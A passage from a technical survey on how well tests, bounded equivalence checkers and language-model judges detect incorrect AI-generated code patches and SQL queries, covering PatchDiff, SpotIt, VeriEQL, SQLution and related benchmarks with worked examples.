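The researchers then looked for smaller test suites that would catch the same errors, and found that past mistakes by models were a much better guide to useful inputs than branch coverage. GPT-4 scored 86.0% on a suite chosen to preserve branch coverage, which caught only a small part of what the full suite caught. It scored 78.7% on a suite chosen to expose wrong programs by other models, which averaged 13.8 tests per task.

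These scores are only of historical interest because the models are long outdated. Some of the lost points may also be false rejects, like those the extended MBPP tests produced.

### PatchDiff: comparing patches in large projects

A SWE-bench patch changes code deep inside a large project, so an input is a piece of code that creates objects and calls functions on them, rather than just a list or a number. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write such code. They applied it to 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified grader. The patches came from three coding agents: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

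Wang and colleagues began with a simpler check. The grader runs only the test files that the developers' pull request changed, but they ran all of the project's test files and looked for tests that passed with the developers' patch and failed with the agent's. They ignored unstable tests and tests of coding style. This showed that 68 of the 877 patches were wrong. For example, a Django patch was meant to restore an old way of encoding session data, but a failing test in another file indicated that the existing decoding function could not read the result.

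PatchDiff then looks for differences that no developer test covers:

1. It skips patches that match the developers' patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records the chain of calls from each test to a function that a patch changed. The first function in the chain that lies outside the test code becomes a target, because developers usually have definite expectations of functions they test directly. PatchDiff takes at most ten targets, starting with the shortest chains.
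3. For each target, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the surrounding code and an example chain from each version. The model compares the patches and writes a test that should pass with one and fail with the other. It makes ten attempts.
4. If tests fail with both patches, the model gets the results from the developers' version and corrects the tests to pass there. It has two rounds to do so. The developers' patch therefore serves as the oracle.
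5. PatchDiff discards tests that enter the project through some function other than a target. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch, and keeps a test if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

For example, in one sympy issue, creating an ordinary two-dimensional point with the *evaluate* setting turned off raised an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not allowed. CodeStory's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever the setting was off, while the developers corrected the check itself. When PatchDiff's test passed an imaginary coordinate with the setting off, the developers' version correctly raised the error, but CodeStory's version created the invalid point.

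PatchDiff flagged 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of these had passed every developer test. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, re-examined these counts in November 2026, without rerunning anything, and worked out how the two checks overlap:

| | PatchDiff finds a difference | PatchDiff finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a developer test | 45 | 23 |
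| Passes all developer tests | 215 | 594 |

PatchDiff missed 23 of the 68 patches that the developer tests exposed as wrong, or about a third. It may also have missed wrong patches among the 594, so the 594 are not known to be correct.

Two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences on the 133 patches where a comparison was possible, while PatchDiff found differences in 56. Pynguin produced tests for only three of the patches and CoverUp for 40, mostly because of crashes and trouble setting up the projects, so the result is little evidence about their search methods.

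### Why a difference is only a lead

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand, comparing each with the issue, the developers' patch and the test results. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 fixed the issue but broke something else, as the sympy patch did. Six fixed only part of the problem, three made harmful unrelated changes, and two contained plain coding errors. In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from a change by the developers that was unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used an input that the program does not have to handle.

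The 51 undecided cases are undecided mostly because the specification doesn't establish which behaviour is correct. In one, the plotting library matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file, because each figure held a reference to its canvas (the object it is drawn on), which could not be saved. CodeStory's patch dropped the canvas, so a reloaded figure has none, whereas the developers' patch keeps the canvas accessible after reloading. The issue requires only that saving works, so either behaviour could be acceptable. Running more inputs would confirm that the patches differ, but not show which is correct.

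An older study that Wu and colleagues review found a similar result for Java patches. It ran random tests on patches for the Defects4J benchmark, using the developers' fixes as references. Of 257 patches that people had labelled correct, 16 behaved differently from the reference. Closer inspection showed that ten of these 16 labels were wrong and the other six differences were false alarms. Investigating the differences was worthwhile, but automatically rejecting all 16 patches would have discarded six correct ones.

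PatchDiff's filter for unstable tests can also let through differences that are not real. As Wu and colleagues note, it requires 20 passes with one patch but only one failure with the other. A test that fails at random in one run out of 20, whichever patch is installed, passes all 20 runs with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that it does so with exactly one of the two patches, and so counts as evidence of a difference, is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%. Requiring 20 failures with the other patch would remove almost all such tests, but would also miss faults that appear only some of the time.

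Wang and colleagues extrapolate from their sample to all 877 patches. If the 260 flagged patches are wrong at the same rate as the sample, 22 in 77, about 74 of them are wrong. The 23 wrong patches that only the developer tests caught bring the total to about 97, or 11% of all the patches. They calculate that these wrong patches inflate the agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average, although they give 6.2 in their abstract.

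The 11% rate relies on extrapolation from a sample with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which by itself puts the rate anywhere from 8% to 14%. Counting only the patches shown to be wrong gives a firmer figure of 79, or 9%. The developer tests exposed 68 of these, and the other 11 were among the 22 that failed inspection.

The larger uncertainty comes from the 51 undecided patches, which the calculation counts as correct. If all of them were wrong, the rate would be about 31%. The calculation also counts the 594 unflagged patches as correct. Wu and colleagues say that the extrapolation depends on the study's sampling assumptions, and they prefer to report the raw counts separately. This is sensible, but the 11% is still useful as a cautious estimate, since counting both groups as correct lowers it. The main risk of overestimation is that some of the 68 patches failed developer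 tests that were too strict.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

PatchDiff needs the developers' patch, so it can only audit issues that somebody has already fixed. An agent working on an open issue has no reference patch and usually writes its own tests to decide whether its code is good enough. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones.

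The benchmark has 619 issues and 82,579 patches from coding agents. The official tests accept 27,749 of these patches and reject 54,830. For each issue, an agent writes a test suite, and the benchmark runs that suite on the old code, on the developers' fix and on every patch. The results for four of the 12 models are as follows, with each issue given equal weight:

| Model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
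|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is the share of issues for which the suite failed on the old code, passed on the developers' fix, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one. This measure is strict because issues have 133 patches on average and a single wrong verdict fails an issue. Larger collections of patches would lower the share further. The differences among the top three models are not statistically significant.

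The acceptance rates are a better guide to practical use. If an agent discarded every patch that failed a suite written by GPT-5.6 Sol, it would lose half of the patches that the official tests accept. The usual check on a generated suite is that it fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites passed this check for 59.3% of the issues, but the check does not prevent the loss of acceptable patches. Some of those patches may be lost because of broken runs rather than faulty tests, since a timeout earns no credit for either acceptance or rejection.

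Some of the labels may also be wrong. A patch counts as "correct" if it passed the official tests, and PatchDiff showed that such patches can still be faulty. A generated suite therefore loses points when it catches a fault that the official tests missed. This probably does not explain the low acceptance rates. If 11% of the patches labeled correct were wrong, a perfect suite would accept 89% of them. At 31%, it would accept 69%, still well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 50%. This is only a rough check, because the 11% and 31% figures come from older agents and different tasks.

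Lu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using a language model and a manual review to remove issues with poor official tests. This mattered most for SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI had found many broken tasks. The model's audit kept 461 of the 731 tasks. Lu and colleagues also removed issues that most test-writing agents handled easily, so the results describe difficult issues rather than typical ones.

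Their example from Caddy, a web server, shows that the labels can depend on behaviour the specification doesn't mention. The server failed to start when a setting called *default_bind* listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. But they accepted one patch labelled incorrect because they did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also rejected one patch labelled correct because they required an error when the setting is empty, which the official tests do not require. The issue mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an error for an empty setting.

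## Bounded equivalence checking

Bounded equivalence checking compares two programs on all inputs up to a chosen size at once by turning the comparison into a logical formula. Differential testing runs the programs on one input at a time, so it checks only the inputs that someone tries.

Let P be the candidate, Q the reference program and K a whole number. The two programs are equivalent up to K if

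P(x) = Q(x) for every permitted input x of size at most K

The size of a list is the number of items in it, and the size of a database is usually the number of rows in each table. K limits the size of an input but not the values in it. A one-item list can contain any integer, so even K = 1 covers infinitely many inputs, and no computer could run the programs on all of them.

### From two programs to one formula

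The checker goes through five steps:

1. It creates a symbolic input of size at most K, which contains unknowns such as a, b and c instead of actual values. It also writes down the conditions that a permitted input must meet.
2. It translates the candidate into conditions that link its output to those unknowns. An *if* becomes two cases, and a loop becomes as many copies of its body as an input of size K can require.
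3. It translates the reference program in the same way, with the same unknowns as input.
4. It adds the assertion that the two outputs differ.
5. It passes everything to an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy all the conditions together.

If the solver proves that no such values exist, the programs are equivalent up to K. If it finds such values, they form a differentiating input, which a tester can run. The verdict is inconclusive if the solver runs out of time or a program uses a feature that the checker can't translate.

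If the translation is accurate, every difference the checker reports is a real difference from the reference program. A pass is weaker evidence, because the programs may still differ on inputs larger than K.

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, give a small example in SQL, the language that most programs use to query databases. A table has an integer column called id. One query returns every id greater than 1, and the other returns every id greater than 2. With K = 1 the table has a single row, and x stands for its id. The conditions are then:

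```
x > 1  →  query 1 returns x
x ≤ 1  →  query 1 returns nothing
x > 2  →  query 2 returns x
x ≤ 2  →  query 2 returns nothing
the two results differ
```

The solver assigns a truth value to each comparison and checks whether any integer fits the combination, rather than trying integers one by one. Both queries return x if x > 1 and x > 2 are both true, and nothing if both are false. No integer makes x > 2 true and x > 1 false. The remaining combination is x > 1 true and x > 2 false, which only the integer 2 fits. Query 1 then returns 2 and query 2 returns nothing, so a table with the single id 2 is a differentiating input. Tests on a database with a million rows would miss this difference if no row had the id 2.

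### The running example with two and three items

The duplicate-removal candidate keeps an item if it differs from the last one kept, whereas a correct reference program checks it against all the items already kept.

With K = 2, the solver checks the symbolic list [a, b] and the shorter lists. Both programs keep a, and both keep b exactly when b ≠ a. The outputs could differ only if b ≠ a and b = a were both true, so the solver reports that no solution exists. This proves the two programs agree on every list of up to two integers.

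With K = 3, the list gains an item c. After two steps, the value last kept is always equal to b: if b differs from a, the candidate has just kept b, and if b equals a, the candidate has kept a, which is the same value. The conditions for keeping c are therefore:

```
candidate:  c ≠ b
reference:  c ≠ b and c ≠ a
```

These conditions give different results only if c ≠ b and c = a. The solver returns one set of values that fits, such as [0,1,0], and the checker rejects the candidate.

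A random tester needed thousands of three-item lists to find this fault reliably when the values ranged from 0 to 999. The solver derives c = a directly from the two programs, so the range of values hardly matters, but the choice of K matters a lot.

Tools for ordinary code work in a similar way. To compare two C functions with CBMC, a tester writes a short function that calls the candidate and the reference with the same unspecified input and asserts that the results are equal. CBMC copies each loop body up to a set number of times and gives the resulting formula to a solver. It can also check whether any input would need more copies. CrossHair has a command that compares two Python functions by running them on symbolic arguments, one path at a time. If it stops before exploring every path, finding no difference does not prove that the functions are equivalent.

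### Translating database queries

SQL suits the method well. Most queries have no loops and keep no state between calls, so once the checker fixes the number of rows in each table, every step of the query produces a limited number of rows.

*VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents the checker that SpotIt relies on. VeriEQL gives each table K symbolic rows and attaches a true-or-false variable to each row to record whether it exists. One formula can therefore cover tables of every size from zero to K rows. A filter keeps the same symbolic rows but marks those that fail its condition as deleted. A join, which combines rows from two tables, produces one symbolic row for every pair. VeriEQL stores each value together with a flag for NULL, the SQL marker for a missing value.

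Databases also have integrity constraints. A primary key, for example, is a column or group of columns that identifies each row, so it can't contain NULL and no two rows can share it. VeriEQL adds these constraints to the formula as the precondition. Without them, the solver could return a database that no real system would accept.

He and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified exercise from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. One table lists each user's friends, and another lists the pages each user likes. The query must recommend pages that user 1's friends like but user 1 does not. A correct query uses an inner join, which returns only rows that match in both tables. An incorrect query uses a left join, which also keeps unmatched rows from one table and fills the missing columns with NULL. If user 1 has no friends, the correct query returns nothing, while the incorrect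 one returns rows that contain only NULL. With two rows per table, VeriEQL finds a database on which the two queries return different results.

When VeriEQL compares results, it normally ignores row order but counts repetitions, so a row that appears twice in one result must appear twice in the other. If the queries sort their results, it compares the order too. He et al. ran it on 24,455 pairs of queries, more than 20,000 of them from LeetCode. It either proved bounded equivalence or found a difference for 77% of the pairs. The best earlier bounded checker did so for less than 2%, largely because it did not support the SQL features and constraints in these queries.

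### How the formula grows

Joins increase the computation needed to check larger bounds. A join of three tables produces 8 symbolic rows when each table has two rows, and 125 when each has five. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Spider, a benchmark for systems that translate questions into SQL. The syntax trees of the two queries have 29 nodes in total, but the formula has 2,916 nodes when each table has at most one row, and 18,001 when each has at most three.

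Their own checker, SQLution, avoids creating a list of symbolic rows for each step. It represents a query as a function that takes any possible row t and returns how often t appears in the result. Suppose one query returns all hotels with fewer than four stars, followed by all hotels that cost less than 500. The other returns only the hotels with fewer than four stars. If hotel(t) is the number of times t occurs in the table, and a bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, the two functions are:

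```
f1(t) = hotel(t) × [stars < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]
f2(t) = hotel(t) × [stars < 4]
```

The queries differ if f1(t) ≠ f2(t) for some row t. That happens exactly when the table contains a hotel that costs less than 500. This formula has 26 nodes, compared with 179 for the list-based version.

SQLution also defines the bound K differently, as a limit on the number of distinct rows rather than the total. For example, one query might return a column and another the same column without duplicates. VeriEQL can't distinguish them at K = 1, because a table with one row has no duplicates. SQLution can, because its table may contain the same row twice. Two checkers that both report "equivalent up to 1" may therefore have covered different sets of databases.

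Ding and colleagues tested SQLution on 997 pairs of queries derived from Spider. It handled all of them, including 271 that were not equivalent, while Polygon, an earlier bounded checker, supported 716. SQLution also reduced the median checking time by 83%. It often saved less than a second per pair, so its wider support for SQL features is probably the more useful improvement. The user still has to choose a bound, and a pass applies only within it.

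### SpotIt on the BIRD benchmark

Klopfenstein and colleagues used bounded checking to audit BIRD, a popular benchmark for text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions in ordinary language into database queries. BIRD's official test runs the generated query and a human-written reference query on one stored database. It accepts the generated query if both return the same rows, ignoring order and duplicates.

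The researchers collected ten systems' answers to 1,533 questions about 11 databases. They ran SpotIt only on queries that had passed the official test, so a system's score could fall but not rise. For each pair of queries, SpotIt searched for a database on which the two returned different results, first with at most one row per table, then two, and so on up to five. Each call to the checker was limited to 600 seconds of processor time.

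SpotIt extends VeriEQL, which originally stored a date as a single integer. That is enough to compare two dates but not to extract the year. SpotIt instead uses separate unknowns for the year, month and day, with conditions for month lengths and leap years. For CSC-SQL 32B, the system with the best official score, this change and better support for text raised the share of queries that the checker could translate from 85% to 95%.

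When the solver found a database on which the two queries gave different results, SpotIt ran both queries on it in SQLite, a widely used database program. It counted the difference only if the results also differed in SQLite. Between 93% and 96% of the databases passed this check, depending on the system. In one false alarm, both queries looked for the author of the most viewed post, but neither post in the database had a view count. VeriEQL and SQLite ordered the two posts differently, and the queries gave the same result in SQLite.

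The researchers also tried each database they had found for one system on the queries of the other nine. This cross-checking needs no solver, so it can expose differences in queries that the checker could not translate. The results for the six systems with the best official scores are as follows, with each system's rank among the ten in brackets:

| System | Official test | SpotIt | SpotIt with cross-checking |
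|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.3% (1) | 58.8% (3) | 57.8% (4) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2) | 59.8% (1) | 59.1% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3) | 55.9% (6) | 55.0% (6) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4) | 59.5% (2) | 59.0% (2) |
| CSC-SQL 7B | 69.2% (5) | 58.5% (4) | 58.0% (3) |
| RSL-SQL | 67.7% (6) | 56.6% (5) | 55.8% (5) |

All ten systems' scores fell, by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points with SpotIt alone and by 10.2 to 14.3 points with cross-checking. For CSC-SQL 32B, the larger drop means that 207 of the 1,094 queries that had passed the official test, or about 19%, differed from the reference on some small database. The four lowest-ranked systems kept their places. The top five systems' official scores are within about two points of each other, so small changes can reorder them.

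For every system, SpotIt took less than four seconds on average to find a difference. To see how much the bound mattered, the researchers ran it on the queries of CSC-SQL 32B with the bound K set from 1 to 7 rows. Going from one row to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three added few. This is plausible, because one row is enough to expose a wrong boundary value, and two are enough for many mistakes about duplicates or sorting. The experiment could not count differences that need more than seven rows, so it does not show that few remain.

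### Faulty reference queries

Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 differences from CSC-SQL 32B. The generated query was wrong in 13 (26%), and the question was ambiguous in another 5 (10%). By subtraction, the reference query was the main problem in about 32. The 13.5-point drop therefore probably overstates how many wrong queries the official test accepts.

If 26% of the 207 differences come from wrong candidates, the official test accepted about 54 candidates it should have rejected, which inflated the system's score by 3.5 percentage points. The sample is small, so the margin of error runs from about 2 to 5 points, but the inflation is still much smaller than the headline drop. The other differences do not all mean that the candidate was right, because a candidate can differ from a faulty reference and still be wrong.

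One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. Two codes, '-' and '+-', stand for normal results. The reference query tries to exclude both with this condition:

```sql
rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

SQLite evaluates the two sides of the OR separately. It treats the text '+-' on its own as false, so the reference query excludes only '-'. The generated query correctly excludes both codes. The two queries return the same date on BIRD's stored database, so that database did not reveal the mistake. SpotIt found a database with a single patient whose result is '+-'. The reference query returns that patient's birth date, while the generated query returns nothing. All ten systems wrote queries that differed from this reference.

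On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference under SpotIt. The researchers inspected these and found that the reference was faulty in 31, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the generated queries were wrong in only 2. This pattern was therefore a useful warning that the reference or the question might be at fault.

In one of the ambiguous cases, the question asks how many male patients with a certain diagnosis had an examination between 1995 and 1997 and did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts examinations, so a patient with two examinations counts twice, while the generated query counts patients. The researchers consider both readings defensible, although the question asks for patients.

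They also speculate that faulty references limit the score a perfect system could get on BIRD. On 294 questions, CSC-SQL 32B and at least eight of the other nine systems failed the official test. If all of those references were wrong, a perfect system would score about 81%. But the check of 36 questions covered queries that had passed the official test, whereas these queries failed it. They may have failed because the questions are hard, and systems built on similar models can easily make the same mistake.

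Liu and colleagues had found faulty references in HumanEval too. A stricter checker makes a faulty reference more harmful, because a system that answers the question correctly now loses the point it had gained when its result happened to match the reference's on the stored database. The new ranking therefore orders the ten systems by agreement with BIRD's references, and a ranking by correctness could differ.

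### Undecided pairs count as passes

SpotIt returns either a differentiating database or none. If the solver runs out of time, or VeriEQL can't translate one of the queries, SpotIt returns none and the generated query still counts as passing. A query that the checker never analysed therefore gets the same score as one it proved equivalent up to five rows.

On BIRD the effect is limited, because VeriEQL could translate between 94% and 97% of the pairs for every system. It could not translate 56 of CSC-SQL 32B's passing queries. If all of these differed from their references, the system's SpotIt score would fall by another 3.7 points, before counting any timeouts.

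Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark modelled on business databases, shows a much larger effect. The researchers used its 135 questions for SQLite and tested two models:

| Model | Passed official test | Of these, translated | Difference found | Official score | SpotIt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSQL | 46 | 28 | 16 | 34.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 29 | 8 | 42.2% | 36.3% |

GPT-5's score fell by only 5.9 points, but VeriEQL analysed barely half of its passing queries. Of those it analysed, 28% differed from the reference, compared with 57% for OmniSQL. About half of the queries that VeriEQL could not translate use window functions, which calculate a value for each row, such as its rank, from a group of related rows. These queries may be harder to write correctly, so the rate among the translated queries may not apply to them.

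SpotIt counts undecided pairs as passes, so it penalises a system only when it has found a database on which the two queries return different results. This is reasonable for establishing a minimum number of differences, but a pass is weak evidence that a query is correct. Undecided pairs are also a problem in training. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes using VeriEQL as a secondary check in the reward, where simplified column types can prevent it from deciding a pair.

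It is better to report undecided cases separately, as *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does for queries that a company keeps after changing a definition. For example, January revenue may subtract refunds that customers received in January, or all refunds for goods sold in January. The two definitions give the same number until someone gets a February refund for a January sale.

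The checker runs each query on a set of small databases that obey the business rules. It reports that the query violates the definition, that no test refuted the query, or that the check was inconclusive and why. It reports bounded conformance only when a solver or a complete enumeration has covered the whole bounded range.

Zhu and colleagues tested 192 pairs of a query and a definition. The query violated the definition in 144 pairs and agreed with it on every test in 36, while 12 pairs remained unresolved. Counting the unresolved pairs as passes would have raised the pass rate from 19% to 25%. A test on the company's current database would have missed 63 of the 144 violations, because those queries gave the right answer on that data.

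### Restricting the search to realistic databases

An SMT solver can return any values that satisfy the formula, including unrealistic ones. SpotIt's databases contain bank accounts and district names filled with the text '2147483648'. A developer could fairly object that a difference that appears only on such data will never affect a user.

Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, respond by adding constraints that they extract from BIRD's example databases. (The original SpotIt paper had used the name SpotIt+ for cross-checking, which is something else.) Their tool looks for five kinds of regularity:

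- the range of a numeric column;
- a short list of permitted values, such as account types;
- columns that never contain NULL;
- pairs of columns in which one value determines the other, such as a country code and a country name;
- pairs of numeric columns in which one value is never larger than the other.

The extraction produced 6,264 constraints. Some held only by coincidence in the example data, so GPT-5.1 classified each one by whether it should hold in general. It kept 1,916 and widened some of the ranges. The solver must satisfy the remaining constraints along with the rest of the formula.

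One BIRD question concerns districts where the average income is more than 8,000 but no more than 9,000. The generated query correctly excludes 8,000, but this reference is also faulty and includes it. Both versions of SpotIt find a database with an income of exactly 8,000, but the later version fills it with real categories from the data, so one district is in Prague. Incomes in the example database start at 8,110, so without GPT-5.1's judgement, the unedited range constraint would have ruled out 8,000 and hidden the difference.

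Other differences disappear once the constraints apply. In one case, the generated query calculates an average with SQL's AVG function, which ignores NULL values, while the reference query divides the sum by the number of all rows. The results differ only if the column contains NULL values, and it has none in BIRD's football data.

Tremante and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten systems with these constraints. Scores fell by 6.1 to 8.8 percentage points, with an average of 7.4. When they reran the audit without the extra constraints, the average drop was 10.4 points, slightly less than in the original study. Roughly 70% of the drop therefore remained with the constraints in place. This answers most of the objection, although the databases are still only as realistic as the constraints.

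The constraints can also exclude too much. They narrow the precondition, and nobody has confirmed that the users of these databases would agree with them. The example databases have no missing values for the type of a chemical bond or the nationality of a racing driver. But the final constraints forbid a missing bond type and allow a missing nationality, so the tool reports one difference and suppresses a very similar one. Tremante and colleagues leave the choice of constraints to the user, which is sensible because whether a value can be missing depends on the specification, and the solver can't determine that.

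### Language models as equivalence checkers

A language model can give a verdict in seconds on whether two programs in any language are equivalent, without a translator for each language feature. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable such verdicts are on 2,400 pairs of programs. Half of the pairs are equivalent, so random guessing would score 50%. The models had to classify each pair without running the code.

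The researchers made equivalent C pairs by removing statements that have no effect, and non-equivalent pairs by removing statements that do. For CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors, a compiler produced different arrangements of the same calculation. For low-level processor instructions, an optimiser searched for alternative programs and proved some of them equivalent. The Python pairs are solutions to programming-contest problems, some of them with renamed variables.

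The contest labels are the least certain. Li and colleagues treat two programs as equivalent if the contest website accepted both, and the website uses a test suite to decide. A model that correctly detected a difference the tests missed would be marked wrong.

Of the 17 models tested, OpenAI's o3-mini had the best overall accuracy, at 78.0%, but scored only 59.0% on the CUDA pairs. Models did best on pairs that differed only in their variable names, with up to 91.2% correct. They tended to misjudge equivalent programs as different when the structure had changed a lot. A grader with this bias would reject correct candidates that solve the problem in an unusual way. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step barely helped.

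The published version, *EquiBench* by Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), covers 19 models. The best accuracies in the two hardest categories were 63.8% and 76.2%. Wei and colleagues conclude that models often base their answers on how similar the code looks. That could also cause false accepts, since a faulty candidate may differ from a correct program by a single character.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Dristi and Dwyer's more recent test of Kimi K2.5 is somewhat more encouraging, although some inputs the model offered as evidence of a difference produced none. Running both programs on the input exposes such a mistake immediately. A verdict of "equivalent" has no such check, because the model provides neither an input to run nor a proof covering a stated range of inputs.

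## Why the search fails for unbounded programs

A bounded proof covers only inputs up to size K. For a program that accepts lists or strings of any length, the proof leaves out nearly all inputs. Raising K extends the limit but doesn't remove it, and each increase takes more computation than the last.

### What a bound does to a loop

Copying a loop's body K times, as CBMC does, is called unrolling. With K = 2, the duplicate-removal candidate becomes roughly this:

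```python
kept = []
if len(items) > 0:
    if not kept or items[0] != kept[-1]:
        kept.append(items[0])
if len(items) > 1:
    if not kept or items[1] != kept[-1]:
        kept.append(items[1])
# a third item would need a third copy
```

The checker can exclude longer lists from the search by adding the condition that the loop has finished. Or it can add an unwinding assertion, which fails if any permitted input would need another copy. If the assertion holds, K copies are enough for every permitted input, and the bounded proof is complete.

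The same limit applies to recursion, where the checker expands a function's calls to itself K levels deep, and to data that grows while the program runs. The list *kept* gains at most one item per pass, so with K copies it can never hold more than K items.

*Kani* (2026), which describes a bounded checker for Rust built on CBMC, gives an example of a complete bound. Its version of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, loops at most 93 times, so a bound of 94 covers every input. Duplicate removal, however, loops once per item, so its unwinding assertion fails at every K unless the specification limits the length of the list.

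### A fault just beyond any bound

A more general version of the faulty candidate compares each item with the last W items it kept, instead of only the last one:

```python
def dedupe_window(items, W):
    kept = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in kept[-W:]:
            kept.append(x)
    return kept
```

With W = 1, this is the original candidate. With W = 2, it handles [1,2,1] correctly but fails on [1,2,3,1], where it keeps the second 1.

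The shortest differentiating list always has W + 2 items. Before the first item x that the candidate and a correct reference program treat differently, both programs have kept the same items. They can disagree about x only if x is in *kept* but not among its last W items. *Kept* must therefore hold at least W + 1 items, so the programs have read at least that many before x, and the list including x has at least W + 2. The candidate gets the list 1, 2, …, W + 1, 1 wrong, and that list has exactly W + 2 items.

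For any K of at least 2, setting W = K − 1 makes the shortest differentiating list K + 1 items long, so the candidate passes the check at K but fails at K + 1. With K = 10, for example, the program that remembers nine items passes the check but fails on a list of 11.

So no single K is safe for all candidates, but for any particular W, K = W + 2 is enough to expose the fault. Long random tests can also find faults that a bounded proof misses. If W is 100, a checker with K = 10 proves agreement on all lists of up to ten items, but one random list of 1,000 items with values from 0 to 999 is practically certain to expose the difference.

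### Small inputs and hidden thresholds

The small-scope hypothesis is that most faults show up on some small input. It is a claim about the mistakes programmers usually make, and many common ones fit it. A wrong comparison, a missing case or a mishandled empty list involves only one or two items. SpotIt found few new differences beyond two rows per table, which also fits the hypothesis.

*Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing random testing tools, offers more support. Its experiment measured how many random inputs a tester needed to find bugs in search trees as the trees grew from three to 30 nodes. Small trees were generally enough, and larger ones made some bugs much harder to find. Those bugs depended on several related inputs, such as a tree and a key, but the generator chose each input independently. However, the experiment could not count bugs that appear only in trees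 with more than 30 nodes.

Some testers rely heavily on the hypothesis. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) describes a tool that can try every input within a chosen scope. Its "large" scope covers integers from −3 to 3 and arrays of up to three items, which gives 1 + 7 + 49 + 343 = 400 lists. Testing all 400 would expose the original candidate but not the version that keeps two items in memory.

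The window example is the better guide when a program contains a size threshold, such as the capacity of a buffer or cache, or the length at which a sorting function switches algorithms. Vectorised loops, which process several items with one instruction, also have one. If a loop handles eight numbers at a time and deals with the leftovers separately, a list of seven never reaches the loop's main part. A tester should look for such constants in both programs and set K above them where possible.

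The constant may not be visible, however. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) reports an AI-written translation that goes wrong on a string of 2³² + 3 characters. The C program stores the length in a 32-bit integer, which is too small for it and ends up holding 3, so the program processes three characters. The Rust version also shortens the length to 3 but goes through the whole string, so it runs past the end of an array and stops with an error. The threshold comes from the size of a C integer, and no practical K would reach it.

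### Why larger bounds cost so much

The number of paths through a program can grow very quickly with K. Suppose the reference program compares each new item with the kept items one by one and stops at the first match. Its path depends on which earlier item, if any, each item repeats, so every pattern of equal and unequal items has its own path. Three items have five patterns: all equal, all different, and three in which exactly two are equal.

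| Items in the list | Paths |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 52 |
| 10 | 115,975 |
| 20 | About 52 trillion |

This growth is called path explosion. A tool such as CrossHair explores one path at a time, so its work grows with the number of paths. CBMC puts all paths into one formula, which grows much more slowly than the number of paths, but the solver may still have to work through many combinations.

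Some operations are hard for solvers even when a program has few paths. The bound of 94 for Euclid's algorithm is complete, but according to *Kani*, the resulting formula is too hard for solvers in practice. The loop has hardly any branches, so the difficulty probably comes from a long chain of remainder calculations on 64-bit unknowns.

Multiplying two unknowns causes a similar problem. A solver that could always quickly find whole numbers x and y greater than 1 with x × y = N could factor large numbers, and much of today's encryption relies on factoring being hard. Long strings also slow the solver because each additional character can add an unknown and more conditions.

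Floating-point numbers, the usual computer representation of fractions, pose a different problem because rounding makes the order of operations matter. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A checker that models every rounding step would report a difference that most users don't care about, and its formulas would be harder to solve. Many checkers therefore treat floating-point values as exact real numbers. The two sums are then equal, but the proof no longer rules out serious rounding errors.

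### Replacing the bound with an invariant

Induction can cover inputs of every length. The tester finds an invariant, a statement that holds before every pass through the loop, and proves that it holds at the start and that if it holds before one pass, it still holds after that pass. When the tester compares two programs, the invariant describes how their variables relate. The solver then has to examine only one pass of each loop, however long the input is.

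The original candidate is correct on sorted lists, so a proof should exist for that precondition. A suitable invariant is:

- both programs have the same list *kept*;
- the items in *kept* are in increasing order, without repeats;
- no unread item is smaller than the last item in *kept*.

At the start *kept* is empty, so the invariant holds, and both programs keep the first item. After that, the next item x either equals the last kept item or is larger. If it is equal, both programs drop it. If it is larger, it is also larger than everything else in *kept*, so both programs keep it. The invariant still holds in both cases, so the two programs return equal results for a list of any length.

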